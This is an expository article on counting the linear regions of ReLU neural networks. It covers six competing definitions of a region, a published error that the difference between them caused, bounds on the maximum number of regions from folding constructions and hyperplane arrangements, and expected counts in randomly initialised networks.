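# Counting linear regions as a measure of neural network complexity and verifiability

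## What is a linear region, and do all authors count the same thing?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units each output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. It computes a continuous function and divides the input space into finitely many parts, called linear regions. On each region, the output is an affine function of the input, that is, a linear function plus a constant. Since 2013, researchers have counted these regions to measure the complexity of the functions a network can compute. The count is also relevant to how much work it takes to prove that a trained network behaves as intended. However, researchers do not all define "linear region" the same way. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions in the literature, and one small network of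 theirs has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition.

### Neurons, layers and activation patterns

A neuron takes a list of numbers x and computes z = w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. It then outputs max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise.

Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. All layers before the output layer are hidden layers, and their number is the depth of the network (some authors add one for the output layer). The output layer applies weights and biases but no ReLU. The input dimension d is the number of coordinates in the input, which is two for a point in the plane and 784 for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels.

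For any particular input, every hidden neuron is either on or off. The full list of these states is the activation pattern of that input, and the set of all inputs with the same pattern is an activation region. Inside an activation region the ReLU amounts to multiplication by a fixed 1 or 0. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b then turns its input h into D(Wh + b), where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With two hidden layers the whole network becomes

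f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

which is affine in x, with linear part W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. A different pattern means different matrices D₁ and D₂, and usually a different affine function.

Activation regions are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of a region stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove this layer by layer in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. A first-layer neuron is on in one half of the input space and off in the other, with a flat boundary between them, so the inputs that share a first-layer pattern form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. Within that set, every second-layer pre-activation z is an affine function of the original input, so each second-layer neuron adds one more half-space. The same argument applies to each later hidden layer. One linear inequality per hidden neuron therefore describes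 an activation region exactly.

### A small case in the plane

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and three neurons in its first layer:

h₁ = max(0, −x), h₂ = max(0, −y), h₃ = max(0, x + y − 1).

The three neurons switch between on and off along the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. These lines divide the plane into seven regions: a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), three regions that share an edge with it, and three that touch it only at a corner. Three neurons have 2³ = 8 conceivable on/off patterns, but no input turns all three on, because x and y would both have to be negative while their sum exceeded 1. Which pattern is missing depends on the weights. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) works through another three-neuron network with seven regions, where no input turns all three neurons off.

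We now add a second layer with a single neuron, h₄ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1), which switches on or off at the boundary h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 1. To the left of the triangle only h₁ is on, so the equation becomes −x = 1 and the boundary is a vertical segment. In the wedge beyond the corner (0, 1) both h₁ and h₃ are on, so the equation becomes −x + x + y − 1 = 1, or y = 2, and the boundary is horizontal. The full boundary is a hexagon with one side in each of the six outer regions. It doesn't cross the triangle, because h₁, h₂ and h₃ are all zero there and the fourth neuron's z is always −1. The six outer regions each split in two and the triangle does not, so the total is 12 + 1 = 13. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a network with this layout, a ring of six segments around a central cell.

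### Hyperplanes, straight and bent

The three lines are an example of a hyperplane arrangement. A hyperplane is the set of points where a non-constant affine function equals zero: a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, the activation regions are the cells into which m hyperplanes cut the input space. If the hyperplanes are in general position (in the plane, no two parallel and no three through one point), the number of cells is

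C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m, and equals zero when i is larger than m. Huchette and colleagues credit the result to Zaslavsky, who published it in 1975. For three lines in the plane it gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

Adding the hyperplanes one at a time shows where the sum comes from. The earlier hyperplanes cut each new one into cells, which form an arrangement one dimension lower, and each cell splits one existing region in two. When m is no larger than d, the sum equals 2^m, so every pattern occurs. When m is much larger than d, the sum is close to m^d/d!. The count therefore depends strongly on the input dimension. A hundred neurons in general position make 5,051 regions with two inputs, about 19 trillion with ten, and 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, with a hundred or more.

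In deeper layers, the boundary at which a neuron switches is no longer flat and is usually called a bent hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for almost all weights, it coincides with a single hyperplane inside each activation region of the earlier layers. Here "almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero when weights and biases are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The bent hyperplane can change direction only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron, as the hexagon does at each of its corners. Unlike flat hyperplanes, bent ones can intersect themselves, Gaines and Bi note, and can consist of several disconnected parts.

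In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) prove that for almost all weights the activation regions, with their boundaries included, are the full-dimensional cells of one polyhedral complex, which is a collection of polyhedra in which any two that meet do so along a common face. The boundaries between regions all lie on the bent hyperplanes.

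The counting rule for straight hyperplanes also holds for bent ones. By a lemma of Gaines and Bi, removing one neuron's bent hyperplane from the complex lowers the number of regions by exactly the number of pieces into which the other neurons divide it. In the hexagon example, the three straight lines form 7 regions and divide the hexagon into 6 pieces, so adding the hexagon gives 13 regions. A fourth straight line in general position would be divided into only 4 pieces, for a total of 11. The two additional regions come from the bending, and such gains, compounded over many layers, let the maximum number of regions grow exponentially with depth.

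### Why anyone counts them

Researchers first counted linear regions to study expressive power. A function with many flat pieces can follow a complicated target more closely than one with few, so the number of regions an architecture can reach gives some indication of what it can represent. Pascanu and colleagues, and soon afterwards Montúfar and colleagues, compared deep and shallow networks this way. Others count the regions of a particular trained network to measure the complexity of the function it has learned. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), for example, identifies each region with an activation pattern and uses the number and structure of the regions as a complexity measure.

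The number of regions also matters for how much computation it takes to verify a network, which means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a given set. A common property is robustness, which holds when no small change to a given image alters the class the network assigns to it. Testing cannot establish this, because the set contains infinitely many images. The regions make the problem finite. Within each one, the network is affine and the inputs are defined by linear inequalities, so a linear program (minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities) can settle whether a linear condition on the output holds there. A method that checks regions one at a time has to solve such a problem for each region that meets the set. Huchette and colleagues consider it prohibitive to inspect every piece directly, because the number of pieces grows so fast with network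 size, and they instead use formulations that encode each neuron's state as a binary variable.

Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, observe that under that encoding the number of regions corresponds to the number of feasible settings of the binary variables. They count only the patterns that occur inside a bounded domain of interest. This is the natural choice for verification, since a region entirely outside the set of inputs under study adds no work. Two authors who define a region the same way can therefore report different numbers for the same network, because one counts over the whole input space and the other over a box.

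### Six definitions

Stargalla and colleagues sort 22 papers by the definition of a linear region each uses. Even the two papers that began the practice of counting regions differ, since Pascanu and colleagues counted open connected regions and Montúfar and colleagues counted closed connected ones. The right-hand column below gives the count under each definition for the example network that Stargalla and colleagues use to show how the definitions differ.

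| Symbol | Name | What counts as one region | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| R₂ | Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension | 5 |
| R₃ | Convex region | A full-dimensional polyhedron in a polyhedral complex with the function affine on every cell; the complex must have as few of them as possible | 4 |
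| R₄ | Open connected region | A largest possible open connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
| R₅ | Closed connected region | A largest possible closed, connected, full-dimensional set on which the function is affine | 3 |
| R₆ | Affine region | A largest possible full-dimensional set on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 |

For every ReLU network the counts obey

R₆ ≤ R₅ ≤ R₄ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₁.

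The example network has inputs x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons, and no biases. The first layer computes a = max(0, x), b = max(0, y) and c = max(0, −y). The second layer computes u = max(0, −a + b − c) and passes b and c through unchanged, since neither is negative. The output is u − b + c. Because b − c = y, the network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

This function has three pieces. It is 0 in the upper left quadrant, −x in the wedge between the positive vertical axis and the diagonal y = x, and −y everywhere else. Each affine function occupies one connected piece, so R₄, R₅ and R₆ are all 3. The −y piece spans 225 degrees, so it is not convex. Covering it takes two convex polyhedra, so R₃ is 4. The activation patterns divide the same piece into the lower left quadrant, the lower right quadrant and the wedge between the positive horizontal axis and the diagonal, so R₂ is 5. On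 the horizontal axis, b and c are both zero. Every neuron is off on the left half of the axis, including the origin, and only a is active on the right half. Neither pattern occurs anywhere else, so R₁ also counts these two rays, although they have no area, and is 7.

The three smallest counts can differ too. A function of one variable that is zero, rises, falls back to zero and stays there has four connected pieces but only three distinct affine functions, since the zero function appears twice, so R₆ is 3 while R₅ and R₄ are 4. Stargalla and colleagues construct a function of two variables for which all three counts differ, with R₆ = 7, R₅ = 8 and R₄ = 9.

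*Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions* (Zanotti, 2025) shows that a function on d inputs built from n different affine functions has at most on the order of n^(d+1) connected pieces. The graph of each affine function is a hyperplane in d + 1 dimensions, so the graph of the whole function runs along the flat faces of an arrangement of n hyperplanes. Such an arrangement has at most on the order of n^(d+1) faces. Zanotti also constructs functions that come close to the bound. The choice between R₄ and R₆ can therefore change a count by a factor polynomial in n, with an exponent that grows with d.

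There are other definitions besides the six listed. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) defines the count as the smallest number of connected sets that partition the input space so that the function is affine on each. The sets need not be open, closed or convex. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the term is ambiguous and distinguishes regions that may be disconnected from the smallest partition into convex regions. Stargalla and colleagues say the right definition depends on the context, so they recommend none over the others and ask authors to say which one they use and why.

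### Properties of the weights, properties of the function

The two activation counts, R₁ and R₂, depend on the network's weights. The other four depend only on the function that the network computes. A network with one input and two neurons shows the distinction in its barest form:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

This network computes f(x) = x. The function has a single piece, so R₃ to R₆ are all 1. The network has one activation pattern for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, so R₂ is 2. At x = 0 both neurons are off, which adds a third pattern, so R₁ is 3. Another network could compute the same function with no hidden neurons.

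Exact cancellation of this kind requires special weights. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for almost all weights, any two activation regions have different gradients if each has at least one neuron on in every layer. For a network with one input and one output, the slope on a region is found by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output whose neurons are all on, then adding these products. With more inputs, the gradient has one such sum per input coordinate. If two activation patterns differ, some neuron is on in one region and off in the other, so the two sums run over different sets of paths. The sums are equal only if the weights satisfy a particular polynomial equation. There are finitely many such equations, and almost all weights satisfy none of them.

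The proviso about every layer matters, and the network with the hexagon violates it. Suppose the fourth neuron's output is the network's output. That neuron is off inside the hexagon, so the output is zero in the triangle and in the inner parts of the six regions around it. These seven activation regions merge into one linear region. The six outer parts have six different affine functions, so the network has 13 activation regions but only 7 linear regions.

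Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that for generic weights, which include almost all weights, two neighbouring activation regions share the same affine function only if every neuron in some layer is off along the wall between them. The activation regions and linear regions therefore coincide on a convex polyhedral set if every layer after the first has at least one neuron on at each input in that set.

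The choice of definition makes little difference for a randomly weighted network with wide layers, because a whole layer is unlikely to be off at once. It matters more for networks with a very narrow layer, and for networks whose weights are special, either because a theorist chose small integers or because someone pruned the network by setting many weights to exactly zero. A result that holds for "almost all weights" may not hold for either kind of special weights. In the example network of Stargalla and colleagues, the neuron that passes c through has z = 0 in the whole upper half of the plane. The older definition of a bent hyperplane, as the set of all inputs with z = 0, would include that entire half-plane in the neuron's "boundary". Grillo and Montúfar avoid this by leaving out any region of the earlier layers on which z is constant, which leaves only the horizontal axis, where the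 neuron does switch. The two definitions agree for generic weights.

### A published error

The difference between open and closed connected regions looks like a technicality, and it has nonetheless led to a false lemma. Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022), in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, ask how many neurons suffice to represent a function with a given number of pieces, and they prove that a quadratic number is enough. Among their supporting results is the claim that two distinct closed connected regions meet only along their boundaries. Zanotti found a counterexample:

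f(x, y) = min(y, max(−x, −1), max(3 − 2x, −x)).

For large y, the function f depends only on x. From left to right, it equals −x, −1, 3 − 2x, and −x again. For smaller y, f equals y. The two areas where f = −x are separate, so there are five open connected regions. But the segment of the line y = −x from (1, −1) to (3, −3) runs through the area where f = y, so f also equals −x on that segment. A closed region can include the segment, which connects the two areas where f = −x. The function then has only four closed connected regions, and part of one lies in the interior of another. An open region where f = −x cannot include the segment, because an open set must contain a small disc around each of its points. The lemma holds if "open" replaces "closed".

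The same bridge causes a problem for Wang's 2022 algorithm, which lists the closed connected regions by merging neighbouring activation regions with the same affine function. Stargalla and colleagues point out that no such merging can produce the region with the bridge, because that region is not a union of activation regions with their boundaries. The algorithm does list the open connected regions correctly if it merges two regions only when they share a wall of dimension d − 1. Zanotti's paper contains a related slip, in which the smallest collections of open connected pieces are equated with collections of largest possible pieces. For an affine function, the plane with a single point removed is a smallest collection because it has only one piece, but that piece is not the largest possible. Stargalla and colleagues regard all three as small inaccuracies and repair each with a more careful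 definition.

From here on, an unqualified "region" means a full-dimensional activation region, which is what R₂ counts. These regions are convex, and each has its own list of inequalities. A verifier that checks a network one activation pattern at a time works on these regions. R₂ is also never smaller than R₃, R₄, R₅ or R₆, the four counts that depend only on the function, so any upper bound on R₂ also applies to them.

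## How many regions can a network have at most?

The number of regions depends on the weights as well as the architecture. With every weight and bias set to zero, any network has a single region. The maximum is the largest count that any choice of weights achieves. For one hidden layer of n neurons on d inputs, it is the hyperplane sum C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), written Z(n, d). For deeper networks, researchers can mostly only find lower and upper bounds on the maximum. According to *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018), they prove lower bounds by constructing networks with many regions, and upper bounds with the theory of hyperplane arrangements.

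### Folding a line

With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one breakpoint, so 20 neurons give at most 21 pieces. The same 20 neurons arranged as ten layers of two can give 1,024 pieces on the interval from 0 to 1. Each pair of neurons computes the tent map

t(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2).

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, where the second neuron switches on, and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The subtraction needs no extra neuron, because the next layer can include it in its weights.

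The second layer applies the same map to t(x). Every value y between 0 and 1 occurs at two inputs, x = y/2 and x = 1 − y/2, so the second layer's single breakpoint, at y = 1/2, appears at both x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. The third layer's breakpoint appears four times, the fourth layer's eight times, and so on. Ten layers produce 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 breakpoints, which separate 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces.

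In *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions*, Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima (2025) state the general rule that if each piece of a function g maps one-to-one onto the whole domain of a function f, then the number of pieces in f(g(x)) is the number in f times the number in g. Adding layers of this kind therefore multiplies the number of pieces, whereas adding neurons to a single layer only adds to it.

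### Folding a space

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes such a layer as folding its input space. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (|x|, |y|) folds the plane along both axes and lays the four quadrants on top of each other. Any cut a later layer makes in the folded plane therefore goes through all four quadrants.

Their construction divides the n neurons of a layer into d groups, one per input coordinate. A group of p neurons folds its coordinate p times, with an alternating sum like the one in the tent map. All the groups together fold a grid of p^d cubes onto a single cube, which the next layer folds again. The last hidden layer doesn't fold. Its neurons cut the final cube with hyperplanes in general position, and every cube of the original grid receives a copy of that pattern. With L hidden layers of widths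 n₁, …, n_L, none smaller than d, the number of regions is at least

⌊n₁/d⌋^d × ⌊n₂/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d × Z(n_L, d),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The earlier bound of Pascanu and colleagues has the factor ⌊n/d⌋ for each folding layer, while the new bound has ⌊n/d⌋^d. With six neurons per layer and two inputs, each folding layer multiplies the new bound by nine and the old one by three. The difference grows with the number of inputs. When d is fixed and every layer has width n, the new bound is polynomial in n and exponential in L. A single layer with the same total of Ln neurons has at most on the order of (Ln)^d regions, which is polynomial in both n and L.

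Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found an inefficiency in this construction. With one input, p neurons make p + 1 pieces, but all p neurons are off on one of them. The layer's output is constant there, so later layers can't divide that piece. Serra and colleagues chose weights that make the output vary on all p + 1 pieces. This raises the factor per layer to (⌊n/d⌋ + 1)^d, provided each layer has at least 3d neurons. With one input and at least three neurons in every layer, it gives the exact maximum, which is the product of n + 1 over all layers. Twenty neurons in such a network can therefore make 121 pieces as two layers of ten, and 3,125 as five layers of four.

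### Upper bounds

The simplest upper bound is one region per on/off pattern, or 2^N regions for N neurons. Counting layer by layer gives a tighter bound. Inside an existing region, the n neurons of a new layer act as n hyperplanes, so they divide it into at most Z(n, d) parts. Multiplying over L layers gives Z(n, d)^L, which grows like n^(Ld) when d and L are fixed. Raghu and colleagues published a bound of this order in 2017.

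Folding achieves the same order, so the growth rate in n is known, but the constants can still differ greatly. When the layers are wide, each layer except the last multiplies the ratio of the upper bound to the folding bound by about d^d/d!, where d is the number of inputs. This factor is 2 for two inputs and about 2,756 for ten.

Narrow layers tighten the upper bound. A layer of w neurons outputs only w numbers, so the hyperplanes of all later layers have at most w independent directions in the input space. For example, after a layer with one neuron, all later cuts within a region are parallel. Montúfar accounted for this in 2017 by replacing d at each layer with the smaller of d and the smallest width up to that point.

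Serra and colleagues extend the argument by considering each region separately. The number of neurons that are on in a region limits how later layers can cut it, because a neuron that is off outputs a constant zero. If k neurons in a layer are on in a region, the layer's output varies in at most k independent directions, and later layers cannot recover the lost ones. If a whole layer is off in a region, later layers cannot cut that region any further.

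A network with two inputs and three layers of three neurons shows the effect. The first layer makes at most seven regions, one fewer than the eight possible on/off patterns. The bound assumes the most favourable case, in which the missing pattern has every neuron off. That leaves one region with three neurons on, three with two on, and three with one on. Where only one neuron is on, the layer's output varies along a line, so the second layer divides the region into at most Z(3, 1) = 4 parts instead of Z(3, 2) = 7. By the same rule, after the third layer each of the four regions with at least two neurons on is divided into at most 40 parts, and each of the other three into at most 16. The network therefore has at most 4 × 40 + 3 × 16 = 208 regions, compared with 7³ = 343 under Montúfar's 2017 bound.

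Hu and Zhang (2018) later tightened both the lower and upper bounds in *Nearly-tight Bounds on Linear Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Hinz and van de Geer then expressed the upper bounds through a matrix computation, which *A General Computational Framework to Measure the Expressiveness of Complex Networks* (2020) describes as a generalisation of the earlier bounds.

### The bounds for two small networks

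The table lists the values of the main bounds for two networks, each with two inputs and three hidden layers. The last row gives the exact maximum if all the neurons were in one layer.

| Bound | Layers of 6, 6 and 6 | Layers of 3, 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower: Pascanu and colleagues | 198 | 7 |
| Lower: Montúfar and colleagues | 1,782 | 28 |
| Lower: Serra and colleagues | 5,632 | does not apply |
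| Upper: Serra and colleagues | 10,648 | 208 |
| Upper: Montúfar, 2017 | 10,648 | 343 |
| Upper: one region per pattern | 262,144 | 512 |
| Exact maximum for a single layer | 172 | 46 |

For the wider network, the best upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of less than two, and the lower bound is more than 30 times the maximum for a single layer. The two refined upper bounds agree because no dimension is lost. In the case the bound assumes, each first-layer region has at least four of the layer's six neurons on, which is more than enough to preserve both input dimensions.

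For the narrower network, these bounds don't settle whether depth helps at all. The maximum lies somewhere between 28 and 208, and a single layer of nine neurons reaches 46. (The 28 comes from a variant of the formula that also uses the neuron left over when three is divided by two. The basic formula gives only 7.)

### When depth lowers the maximum

Folding needs several neurons per input coordinate, and networks with many inputs may not have them. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer of N neurons can produce all 2^N patterns. Serra and colleagues prove that, in this case, a deep network with the same number of neurons divided equally among its layers has a strictly smaller maximum. For example, with nine neurons and a 784-pixel greyscale image as input, one layer can make 512 regions, while three layers of three can make at most 211. The theorem does not cover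 image classifiers with thousands of neurons, but it shows that depth does not always raise the maximum.

The order of the layers matters too. With six or more inputs, a layer of six neurons followed by a layer of two has an upper bound of 247 regions. In the reverse order the bound is 37, because the first layer's two neurons give the next six an input with at most two dimensions. Serra and colleagues counted the regions of small trained networks and found that layer order had a similar effect.

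The effect of depth looks different when networks are compared by their number of parameters (weights and biases). Two adjacent layers of width n need n² weights between them, so with a fixed number of parameters, deeper networks must be narrower. Su and Liu (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, show that with at most Λ parameters and T hidden layers, the maximum number of regions grows as Λ^(d⌈T/2⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Adding a second hidden layer doesn't change the exponent, but adding a third doubles it. Networks that alternate wide and narrow layers can reach this rate, because a narrow layer between two wide ones keeps the number of weights low. Su and Liu also study Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection has its own trainable piecewise linear function. With T such layers, the number of regions can grow as Λ^(dT).

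### Convolutional layers and ternary weights

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions of an image. Each neuron receives only a patch of the input, so the layer's hyperplanes are usually not in general position and the formula Z(n, d) overestimates the number of regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact maximum for one such layer.

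Xiong and colleagues' smallest example has three pixels in a row and filters that cover two neighbouring pixels, so each filter has two positions. Eight filters make 16 neurons and at most 585 regions, whereas a fully connected layer of 16 neurons can make Z(16, 3) = 697. Z(16, 3) counts one region for every set of three hyperplanes, but three neurons at the same position depend on the same two pixels, so their hyperplanes cannot cross at a single point. Each of the two positions has 56 such triples, so the maximum is 697 − 112 = 585. Xiong and colleagues also show that random weights from a continuous distribution reach the maximum on average, so for a single layer the maximum is also the typical value.

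With two convolutional layers, the bounds are much looser. For an input of four pixels, two filters in the first layer and eight in the second, the lower bound is 4,680 and the upper bound is 819,115. Xiong and colleagues sampled two billion inputs to networks with random weights and found 4,822 regions. Sampling can miss small regions, and other weights might produce more, so the true maximum could still be far above the lower bound.

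Ternary networks, whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or +1, save memory and computation. The folding construction needs larger integers, such as the 4 in the tent map. Nakahara and colleagues build these by copying a signal into several neurons and adding the copies. The maximum number of regions still grows exponentially with depth. But to match the guarantee for ordinary networks, the construction has to roughly double the width and then either square the doubled width or double the depth. If every layer uses ReLU, the width has to double once more.

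For a network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 24 neurons, the simplified folding bound guarantees 12⁸, or about 430 million, regions with unrestricted weights. The ternary bound guarantees 4⁴ = 256 regions for a network of the same size with ReLU in every second layer. Both numbers are lower bounds, so ternary weights may reduce the maximum number of regions by less than this comparison suggests.

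### Does a higher maximum mean more expressive power?

Many authors treat the maximum number of regions as a measure of expressive power. For example, *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) concludes from the folding bound that deep networks are "exponentially more expressive than shallow ones" with the same number of parameters.

A network cannot exactly represent a function with more linear pieces than its maximum number of regions. The ten-layer tent function has 1,024 pieces, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 neurons to compute it. As Xiong and colleagues recount, Telgarsky showed that some deep networks of constant width compute functions that much shallower networks cannot even approximate without exponentially many neurons. Folding also helps networks approximate ordinary functions. According to Nakahara and colleagues, a similar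 sawtooth construction underlies Yarotsky's 2017 proof that adding depth is more efficient than adding width for approximating functions in Sobolev spaces, which are classes of functions with a specified degree of smoothness.

A high maximum alone is weaker evidence, because reaching it may require very special weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network with 2^n teeth and 3n + 4 neurons, and most of the linear pieces disappeared. They also prove that in randomly initialised networks the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

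Montúfar and colleagues argued that their count is not confined to isolated weights. Every region has positive volume, so a small enough change to the weights preserves all of them, and randomly drawn weights have a positive chance of producing at least as many regions. They concede that this chance may be very small.

Some changes reduce the count much more than others. The ten-layer network's function still has 838 pieces if every tent peaks at 0.95 instead of 1, but it has only two if every tent peaks at 1/2 or lower, because one layer's output then never exceeds the next layer's breakpoint.

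Even with ideal weights, the regions are copies of each other. The ten-layer tent network has 61 weights and biases that determine all 1,024 pieces, so adjusting one piece moves many others. A single layer of 1,023 neurons could place each breakpoint independently, but it would need 3,070 weights and biases. The deep network can therefore produce only a small subset of the functions with 1,024 pieces. Montúfar and colleagues acknowledge this rigidity and suggest that it may help deep networks to generalise. Regions can also be redundant in trained networks. Plate and colleagues cite an analysis in which many regions carried similar affine functions.

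*On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier, 2020) shows that two architectures with different abilities can have similar maximum region counts. A permutation-invariant network gives the same output when its inputs are reordered, so it cannot represent or approximate any function for which the order matters. A fully connected network has no such restriction. Yet when both have n inputs and one hidden layer of mn neurons, the maximum number of regions grows as m^n for both. The invariant network's count is high because of its symmetry, since each region can have up to n! copies, one for each ordering of the inputs.

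Takai and colleagues propose counting distinct linear functions instead. They count two regions as one if a rigid motion (a shift, rotation or reflection) carries one onto the other and also matches the functions on them. They compare the usual count to the number of pixels in an image, and theirs to the number of colours. For fixed m, the new count grows exponentially with n for the fully connected network but only polynomially for the invariant one. Xiong and colleagues also compare raw maxima across architectures to conclude that convolutional networks are more expressive per parameter than fully connected ones, so their conclusion would need a similar check.

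The refined count does not remove the problem of copying. It assigns the ten-layer tent function a complexity of 1, since all 1,024 pieces have the same length and steepness. If the tents peak at different, suitably chosen points, all the pieces have different lengths and the refined count is 1,024 again. Takai and colleagues use this construction to prove that their measure satisfies the same lower bound as the usual one, and so also grows exponentially with depth. But the positions of the ten peaks still determine all 1,024 lengths. If the peak in layer i is at aᵢ, each length is a product of ten factors, one per layer, each equal to either aᵢ or 1 − aᵢ.

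## How many regions does a typical network have?

Training usually starts from random weights and biases. A common scheme, He initialisation (after Kaiming He), draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/m, where m is the number of inputs to the neuron. The typical number of regions can then be defined as the average over such draws. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that random parameters tend to give far fewer regions than the maximum.

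Hanin and Rolnick published the two central results in 2019. One, already mentioned, is that the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The other is that, with d inputs and N neurons, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)^d/d!. The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how concentrated the biases are. Depth affects the bound only through these two quantities.

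### Crossing a level

On a line, the regions are intervals, and each boundary between two intervals is a point where some neuron switches on or off. Let g(x) be a neuron's weighted sum without its bias b. The neuron switches wherever g(x) = −b, so it adds one boundary each time the graph of g crosses the horizontal line at height −b.

If b is equally likely to take any value in an interval of length s, the expected number of crossings is at most V/s, where V is the total amount that g rises and falls along the segment. This is because the number of crossings, integrated over all heights, equals V. If the slope of g is never steeper than G, V is at most G on a segment of length 1, so N neurons add at most NG/s boundaries on average.

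A neuron can therefore add many boundaries only if g is very steep or the bias is finely matched to g. In the ten-layer tent network, the last layer receives a function with slope 512 or −512 everywhere, which crosses the height 1/2 at 512 points between 0 and 1. Dividing that function by 512 reduces the slopes to 1 and −1, but the function then ranges only from 0 to 1/512. A random bias from an interval of length 1 that contains this range falls inside it with probability 1/512, so the average number of crossings is one. Hanin and Rolnick argue that a sensible initialisation makes both steep functions and finely matched biases unlikely.

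The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a simplified version for fixed weights and random biases. The proof bounds the probability of at least t crossings by V/(st) and then sums over t. The result has an extra factor that grows with the depth and the logarithm of the width, but the bound is still far from exponential in depth.

Hanin and Rolnick allow much more general distributions and derive an exact formula for a neuron's expected number of boundaries per unit length. At each point x, this is the average of |g′(x)| times the probability density of b at −g(x). The average includes only cases where a path of switched-on neurons leads from that neuron to the output, since otherwise the switch doesn't affect the function. They also prove a lower bound proportional to N for ReLU networks.

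They checked the result on networks for MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Before training, the number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image was very close to the number of neurons.

The same rule appears to hold over an infinite line. Chen, Gamst and Walker (2018), in *Knots in random neural networks*, counted the breakpoints of random one-input networks in 35 sizes, with one to five layers of 10 to 200 neurons. The count differed from the number of neurons by less than 0.1% on average, with a standard deviation of about 9%. They conjectured that each neuron creates one breakpoint on average.

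Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, proved this for He initialisation with normally distributed biases, in the limit of very wide layers. If the biases have standard deviation σ, a neuron in layer k switches between −a and a an expected

(2/π) · arctan(a√2 / (σ√k))

times. As a grows, this tends to 1 for every layer and every σ. Half of the expected switches lie within σ√(k/2) of the origin, so neurons in later layers tend to switch farther out.

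### The bound for several inputs

Hanin and Rolnick's theorem for d inputs has four conditions:

1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. Any group of biases has a joint density, even with all the weights and all the other biases fixed.
3. There is a number C_grad such that, for every neuron, every input and every m ≥ 1, the average of the m-th power of the gradient's length is at most C_grad^m. (The gradient is that of the neuron's weighted sum with respect to the network's input.)
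4. There is a number C_bias such that the joint density of any k biases, given everything else, is at most C_bias^k.

The first two conditions rule out exact coincidences among the parameters, and the other two rule out steep functions and tightly concentrated biases. Condition 3 is stronger than necessary. Normally distributed weights cannot satisfy it for all m at once, because their gradients have no upper limit, but the proof uses only powers up to d.

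Under these conditions, the expected number of regions that meet a cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most (TN)^d/d! when N ≥ d, and at most 2^N when N ≤ d. The cube must be larger than a minimum size that depends on the two constants.

The proof bounds the number of regions by counting their corners. A region that meets the cube has at least one corner inside the cube or on its surface. With two inputs, a corner in the interior is a point where two neurons switch at once, and at most four regions meet there. In general, a corner where k neurons switch touches at most 2^k regions. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the k neurons, and extending the one-dimensional argument shows that each choice produces, on average, a bounded number of corners per unit of volume. In the sum over k, the largest term has k = d and gives the factor N^d/d!.

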